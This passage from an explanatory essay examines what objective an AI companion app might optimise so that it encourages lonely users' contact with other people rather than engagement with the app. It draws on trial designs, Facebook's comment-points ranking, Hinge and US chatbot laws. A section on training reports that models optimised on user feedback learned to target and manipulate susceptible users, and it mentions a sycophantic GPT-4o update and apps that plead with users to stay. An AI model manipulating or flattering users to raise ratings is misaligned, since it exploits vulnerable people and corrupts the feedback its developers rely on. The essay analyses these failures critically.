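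The main outcome would be how much contact participants had with other people in the sixth month, measured with a week of daily reports. Conversations with the app wouldn't count, and calls from the coordinators shouldn't either, or the human programme would do well even if nobody made a friend. The researchers would also measure loneliness with the UCLA scale, which could show that the plain app makes people feel less lonely without increasing their contact with others.

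Before random assignment, each participant would privately name up to three people they are in touch with or would like to be in touch with. With the participant's permission, the researchers would ask these people at the start, at three months and at six months how often they are in touch with the participant, how close they feel, and whether the contact is a pleasure or a duty. Collecting the names first prevents the app from influencing who is on the list. Participants shouldn't have to name a relative they are afraid of, and those who can't name anyone should stay in the trial, since they may have the most to gain. At the end, the researchers would also ask participants about people they had met during the trial.

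Joan's answers would be a check on Ruth's. If Ruth reports four visits a month and Joan remembers two, Ruth's figure may be too high. If both report four but Joan now feels obliged to come, the app has increased contact but left her worse off. Researchers should put friends who both want to take part in the same group. Otherwise, if Ruth has the app and Joan is in the comparison group, any extra calls Ruth makes to Joan also raise Joan's count.

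To detect one extra contact a week, the trial would need about 250 people per group to finish. If a fifth dropped out, it would have to recruit just over 310 per group, or about 940 in all. It might need more, because contact probably varies more over six months than over the four weeks of the BOCCO emo trial. The trial also couldn't show whether any of the three options was better than nothing unless it added an untreated group, which would require about 310 more people.

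An app trial could realistically recruit this many people, since Fréget and colleagues' trial had more than 12,000 participants. Robots cost far more per person, so several care providers would probably have to run a joint trial and count visits the same way.

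## What objective would reward bringing people together instead of holding attention?

Developers train or tune an AI system to increase some quantity, called its objective function. The choice of quantity largely determines which kind of app Ruth gets, and it can go wrong even if nobody wants to keep her from Joan. If the quantity is minutes of use, another story at bedtime increases it and a visit from Joan reduces it, so training favours the story.

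### The two objectives as formulas

For one user over T days, an engagement objective can be as simple as this:

engagement = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T

Here m₁ is the number of minutes she spends in the app on day 1, m₂ the number on day 2, and so on up to day T. The company can average this total over all its users every night.

A facilitation objective has to compare two situations:

facilitation = V(with) − V(without)

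V(with) is the user's valued contact with other people over a period in which she has the system. V(without) is what it would have been over the same period if she hadn't. Each V adds up her contact with everyone she is in touch with:

V = (r₁ × h₁) + (r₂ × h₂) + … + (r_n × h_n)

- n is the number of people she is in touch with.
- h₁ is her hours of contact with person 1, say Joan, whether face to face, by phone or in writing.
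- r₁ is how much that contact was worth, from −1 (somebody would much rather have avoided it) to 1 (both were very glad of it). Ruth and Joan each give a rating and the lower one counts, so Ruth's pleasure can't make up for Joan's reluctance.

A positive result means that the system brings about more valued contact than it displaces.

Some of these choices are debatable. Counting hours undervalues a two-minute call on the anniversary of a husband's death, and using the lower rating might give no credit for visiting a bad-tempered brother in hospital. A developer could count occasions instead, or ask only the user. But any sensible version needs the ratings, because otherwise an hour of quarrelling counts as much as an hour of cards. It also needs the comparison, so that the app gets no credit for contact it did nothing to cause. If Ruth's sister rings every Sunday at six, an app rewarded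 for V(with) alone could learn to suggest the call at half past five.

### Three apps and three rankings

Suppose a charity tests three apps with lonely people over 70. It randomly assigns 400 people to each app and another 400 to no app, then measures an average week in the third month. All the numbers are invented.

- The companion chats every evening for as long as the user likes.
- The go-between asks whom the user would like to see, helps with the message, arranges the visit and ends the conversation.
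- The nudger prompts users to send their friends stickers and "thinking of you" messages, and shows how many days in a row they have done so.

| Average per person per week | No app | Companion | Go-between | Nudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app | 0 | 420 | 35 | 90 |
| Messages to and from other people | 20 | 15 | 30 | 110 |
| Hours of contact × rating | 6 × 0.8 | 5 × 0.8 | 8 × 0.8 | 6 × 0.8 + 1.5 × (−0.2) |
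| Valued contact | 4.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Valued contact gained | – | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.3 |

The nudger's users have as much ordinary contact as people with no app, plus an hour and a half of trading stickers, which their friends find mildly annoying. Each measure picks a different winner:

| Ranked by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app | Companion | Nudger | Go-between |
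| Messages between people | Nudger | Go-between | Companion |
| Valued contact gained | Go-between | Nudger | Companion |

A company that optimised for minutes of use would drop the only app that helped. Minutes of use and valued contact won't always rank apps in opposite orders, though. An app that connected people with each other and also chatted with its user for an hour a night could rank first on both, if the user would otherwise have spent that hour watching television.

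Subtracting what happens without an app doesn't change how the three apps rank, because random assignment made the groups alike. But it does show that the companion and the nudger left people worse off, so the charity would do better to offer no app than either of them. The charity couldn't have learned this by comparing the apps only with each other.

### Facebook's points for conversation

Counting messages between people seems a reasonable compromise, since a server can do it and messages at least involve other people. Facebook tried something similar, announcing in January 2018 that its News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees, would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, described the aim as being more about connecting with people and "less about consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced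 a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*).

Changes to the feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 5%, according to Fortune (2018), and Mark Zuckerberg told investors to expect people to interact more over time. The case is more instructive because Facebook accepted this drop instead of only trying to maximize time spent.

Facebook's engineers had to turn "meaningful" into a number. Internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021) show a points system that gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how the people involved were connected. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a reaction was worth 5 because Facebook reasoned that it signalled a greater emotional impression than a like. The first version took just over a month to build, according to an internal note quoted by CNN. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN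 that the company had drawn on significant research and tested various versions before launch.

Take two invented posts. A photo of a grandchild's birthday gets 50 likes and 3 substantial comments, and an insulting post about immigrants gets 5 likes, 30 angry faces and 40 substantial comments, most of them furious:

birthday photo = 50 × 1 + 3 × 30 = 140

insulting post = 5 × 1 + 30 × 5 + 40 × 30 = 1,355

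This is a simplification, because the real system predicted how each viewer would react, but it shows the system's general tendency. Jonah Peretti, who ran the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the system in 2018. His example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks that nearly all white people have supposedly made, which drew about 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares. Many of the comments were attacks on BuzzFeed or arguments between commenters about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting seen.

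A 2019 report summarised by Nieman Lab found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, and that the angry-face reaction dominated many pages. Facebook's researchers found that posts with many angry faces were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company lowered the angry face's weight in stages, eventually to zero. Surveys had also shown that people disliked getting angry faces on their own posts, so asking users would have revealed the problem.

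Facebook disputes the wider blame, saying in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* that the change prioritised posts that start conversations and that partisan division is much older than the ranking. That may well be right about politics, but in terms of the formula above, the points system gave every comment a positive rating, whatever the people involved thought of the exchange. It also recorded only what happened on Facebook, so two old friends who saw each other's photos and met for lunch added nothing to the score.

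### Why valued contact is hard to train on

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a reply, receives a score, and becomes slightly more likely to write replies like the ones that scored well. Developers repeat this very many times, so they need scores that are quick and cheap to collect and that each apply to a particular reply. A thumbs-up from the user meets all three conditions.

A visit from Joan meets none of them. It happens in Ruth's kitchen, and the app has no record of it. It may come two months after the conversation that prompted it. By then the app has sent Ruth perhaps a thousand replies, and nobody can tell whether the visit was due to the one about the opera, the one that mentioned Joan, or Joan's own decision to drop in.

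The comparison with life without the system is harder. V(without) has to be estimated from people who don't have the system, so it is only an average, and individuals vary a lot around it. In the trial of the talking robot BOCCO emo, changes in people's monthly contacts had a standard deviation of about 16, so one extra visit by one user is almost no evidence of the system's effect.

Developers could ask users whether they have seen anyone, but a system can get better answers without increasing contact. Users who are fond of an app may give overly favorable answers, especially if the app itself asks the question, as ElliQ did in its maker's survey. Training on these answers makes the problem worse because it rewards any trick that improves them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback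 from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users could be manipulated, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Average ratings would hardly reveal this, and lonely people who are attached to an app could plausibly be among those manipulated.

This problem also occurs with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered people. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

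A system could check for itself by reading call logs, tracking location or listening for voices in the room. Some products already come close. Under ElliQ's code of ethics, the robot should identify whom it is speaking to and whether anyone else is present, so that, for example, it doesn't discuss medication in front of a guest. A robot that can do that could also count guests. The company promises in the code to share data only with the user's explicit permission, but Berlinger and colleagues point out that a robot in a private home may detect people other than its main user. Ruth can agree to have her visitors counted, but that doesn't mean her visitor Joan has agreed to it.

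### Scoring the outcome instead of the conversation

Some recent research tries to train models on the later consequences of their answers. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise customers. If a chatbot wrongly assures a customer that a product has a certain feature, she may rate the conversation highly and find out the truth only when the product arrives. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences of the advice and collected ratings after the simulated outcome was known. Models trained on these delayed ratings misled users less than models trained on immediate ones, and in an experiment with people they were better at helping participants reach their goals.

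*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) does something similar within a conversation. It scores a reply by simulating how the exchange might continue, so a question that slows the conversation down can still score well if it leads to a better result later.

For Ruth, this would mean scoring Monday's chat on what had happened by the following Sunday. The weak point is the simulation. A customer who discovers that her television lacks a feature is fairly easy to simulate, but a simulated Joan would reflect the developer's guesses about how a 74-year-old neighbour reacts to an invitation after months of silence. A model trained on those guesses would learn to get visits from the simulated Joan. The developer would have to check the simulation against real visits regularly, which brings back the measurement problems on a smaller scale.

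### What a company could do anyway

A company can leave a small share of its users out at random, which engineers call a holdout. Suppose an app has 10,000 users and withholds its contact features from 500 of them. Using the BOCCO emo figure, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is:

2.8 × 16 × √(1/500 + 1/9,500) ≈ 2 contacts a month

That is enough to tell whether the whole app works. It gives only one score per version every few months, so a company couldn't use it to train a model reply by reply, but could use it to decide which version to release and to test quicker proxies. If versions that lead to more confirmed visits in the first two weeks also lead to more contact after six months, the company can train on confirmed visits for a while. It would have to repeat the check, because confirmed visits may stop predicting contact once a model has learned to increase them.

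Holdouts are also easy to rig. A company could count only visits arranged through its app, which people without the app can't have. It could stop after three weeks, while the novelty lasts, or give the holdout group something tedious. Leaving lonely people out to measure an effect is also uncomfortable, though much easier to defend when there aren't enough places for everyone. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI* reports that Wisconsin, Florida and New York provide ElliQ to selected groups. If more people qualify than there are robots, drawing lots is at least as fair as first come, first served, and it also creates a comparison group.

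Surveys after a meeting are quicker, and asking both people is better than asking one. If only Ruth rates the visit, an app can score well by sending her to people who are too polite to refuse. If both ratings count, it scores well by suggesting the people who are easiest to get along with, so Joan gets suggested every week and Malcolm's brother, who isn't always pleasant company, never does. The ratings have to stay private, since Joan won't give two out of ten if she thinks Ruth will see it. The company also needs Joan's permission to contact her, which gives it a list of potential customers it may be tempted to market to.

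Sutherland (2026), in *What if AI could bring out the best in people*, suggests asking participants to choose a goal before they test an assistant, then asking several weeks later whether they are closer to it. Sutherland helps make such an assistant, Jevity, so she has an interest in the result, but the idea is sound and inexpensive. Participants can judge their own progress, since someone who wants to get back to her walking group knows whether she went on Tuesday. The method also avoids arguments over how many hours a phone call is worth, because the user has decided what matters. However, an assistant that helps set the goal can steer people towards goals they would have met anyway, so participants should write theirs down before they first use it.

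A company can also cap how often its system starts a conversation, as ElliQ's code does. That doesn't limit how long the system keeps a conversation going, and a companion that stops at a cliffhanger can rely on the user to start the next one. A cap on total minutes covers both cases but penalises the evening when Ruth needs to talk for two hours. Either cap only limits harm, because an app can stay within it and never mention Joan.

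The last option is to reward a system for what happens to a group. For a card club, the score could be how many of its members are still coming after six months. Flattery is less likely to raise that score than one person's rating, and nobody has to work out which reply deserves the credit. But a group's average can rise when its most awkward member leaves, and the system could learn to make that happen, for example by always scheduling the game on an evening when that member can't come. To prevent this, the score would have to include everyone who belonged at the start and give extra weight to whoever is doing worst. Data would also accumulate slowly, since a thousand card clubs provide only a thousand scores.

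### Hinge asks whether the date happened

The dating app Hinge, which advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", went further than most products in asking about life outside the app. In 2018 it introduced "We Met". A few days after two people exchange phone numbers, the app privately asks each of them whether they went on a date and whether they would like to see that type of person again. Hinge uses the answers to improve its recommendations.

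The feature deals with several of the difficulties. A date is a definite event, usually within a week or two of the conversation, so memory and credit are less of a problem. Both people can report on it separately, and both are Hinge users who agreed to its terms, so the company doesn't have to approach an outsider like Joan.

Hinge still can't tell from the answers how many dates its users would have had without it. Many people use two or three dating apps at once, and some would have met somebody at work. The people it worked best for may also have deleted it before they were asked. A first date is also only an early proxy for a good relationship, and a system that learned only from first dates would favour people who are charming for one evening.

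Hinge also loses paying customers when couples delete the app. In February 2024, a group of users sued Hinge's owner, Match Group, alleging that the company's apps were designed to keep people compulsively using and paying for them. Match Group called the suit ridiculous. Whatever the suit's merits, a company that asks users a good question about their dates may still optimise for something else. It can use the answers to choose whom to recommend and a different measure to decide notifications and prices.

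### Ranking for approval across a divide

Facebook's points system counted a row between two camps as a success. In 2022 the researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed "bridging-based ranking", which instead favours content approved by people who usually disagree. The best-known working example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not.

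The software estimates each rating from five numbers:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The Community Notes algorithm works out raters' viewpoints from which notes the same people tend to like, without being told who is on the left or right. It publishes a note only if the note's helpfulness, the part of its ratings that viewpoint doesn't explain, is high enough.

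Suppose there are two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and 80% of the raters belong to the first. In the first camp, 90% rate note A helpful, against 10% in the second. Note B gets 60% from each. On a simple vote, A wins:

A = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, B = 60%

This example leaves out the average rating and the raters' generosity to keep the arithmetic short. Note A's ratings then split into a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0, so it ranks higher, even though the larger camp preferred Note A.

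People can game the method by voting with the other side for a few weeks, until the software classifies them as members of that side, and then all approving the same note. The method also holds back true notes that one camp refuses to accept, which on a disputed subject may be the ones readers most need.

Some evidence suggests that ranking can change how political camps feel about each other. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. People who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party warmed towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing people more such posts had the opposite effect. The experiment tested reducing exposure to hostility, not promoting bridging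 posts. The shift was small, but it came from changing only the order of posts.

The method has the same limit for relationships as the Habermas Machine, whose participants approved a common statement without ever talking. Ruth and Malcolm could both approve a post about closing their street without talking to each other. The method might do more inside a conversation. A chat facilitator rewarded only for messages that both Ruth and Malcolm found helpful would have little reason to take sides, and it would get no reward for a joke at Malcolm's expense, even if Ruth enjoyed it.

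### Who pays when the user needs the app less?

An app that sells advertising earns more with each minute of use. A subscription weakens that link, because light and heavy users pay the same fee and heavy users cost more to serve. But the company still wants people to keep subscribing. Suppose a companion app costs £10 a month and a lonely subscriber would keep it for 20 months. If the app helps her rebuild her social life and she cancels after six, the company earns £60 instead of £200. To make up the difference, her recommendation would have to bring in at least three new subscribers who also stay for six months. This may be part of the reason some companion apps plead with users to stay when they say goodbye.

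Someone else, such as a public insurer, can pay. In March 2026, Washington became the first US state to cover ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reports that the robot is available to suitable people in two long-term care programmes, with no cap on numbers. A public insurer doesn't depend on Ruth staying lonely, and it may save money on her care if she makes friends who look in on her.

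Payers have their own priorities. Dor Skuler, the head of Intuition Robotics, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to shift from describing ElliQ's benefits for older adults to describing its benefits for a health plan, which are "measured in ROI" (return on investment). For Washington, the return comes from keeping people out of nursing homes for longer, and visits from friends are at most a means to that. ElliQ's newer features include check-ins, screening questionnaires, and estimates of fall risk and of how well someone is managing daily tasks. These all work better the more a person talks to the robot, so a payer who wants them also has a reason to want engagement.

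Participants in Washington State's pilot engaged with ElliQ an average of 60 times a day, according to Fierce Healthcare. A page from ElliQ's maker for the state's case managers advertises more than 45 interactions a day, along with the percentages of users who report better health and less loneliness, but gives no figure for calls or visits. Yet Berlinger and colleagues, who include Skuler, interpret the company's principle on human connection to mean that it is ethically unsound for metrics and marketing to put interaction with an AI ahead of interaction with people.

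A state can reasonably check that its robots are being used, and a minimum level of use would be enough for that. It could tie part of the payment to how much contact clients have with other people. If Washington had introduced the robot in half its counties first, it could have paid a bonus based on how much more contact clients in those counties had than similar clients elsewhere. The maker might then steer robots towards sociable clients, so the comparison would have to include everyone eligible, whether or not they took one. It would also be worth writing into the contract another of the code's principles, that the company will never exploit a user's trust to sell her products, because a company can revise its own code.

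Investors are also backing the idea that AI should work between people. The start-up humans&, whose founders include former researchers from Anthropic and xAI and the Stanford psychologist Noah Goodman, raised $480 million in January 2026 at a valuation of about $4.48 billion. *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* (Johnivan, 2026) reports that the company wanted to build AI into everyday tools, such as text messaging between friends, relatives and colleagues. It had around 20 staff and had not released a product.

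The company's diagnosis matches the problem described here. Felicis, one of its investors, published the argument that current reward systems train models to pursue the most immediate "right" outcome, while groups of people depend on how things go over the long term. A model that reads a whole family's messages would have far more to learn from than one that hears only Ruth's side. But it would also have access to their private conversations, and its developer could score it by the number of messages they send, as Facebook did with comments, even though that number also rises when the family is arguing about the will.

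### What the companion-chatbot laws require

New York and California both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's took effect that November. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

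California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. Operators must make clear that their chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue.

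Neither law, as passed, limits what a company may train its chatbot to increase, or requires the company to encourage users' contact with other people or measure whether that contact rises or falls. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote.

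That provision would have covered the pleas to stay, but it might have been hard to apply, because a go-between that asks on Friday how the visit went also encourages its user to come back. A regulator could more easily leave the design to large operators but require them to run holdouts and publish the effect on users' contact with other people, as drug companies have to publish trial results.

Under the current rules, the companion in the charity's trial would have to tell its users each evening that it isn't human. They use it for about an hour a night, so they would never reach the three-hour reminder.
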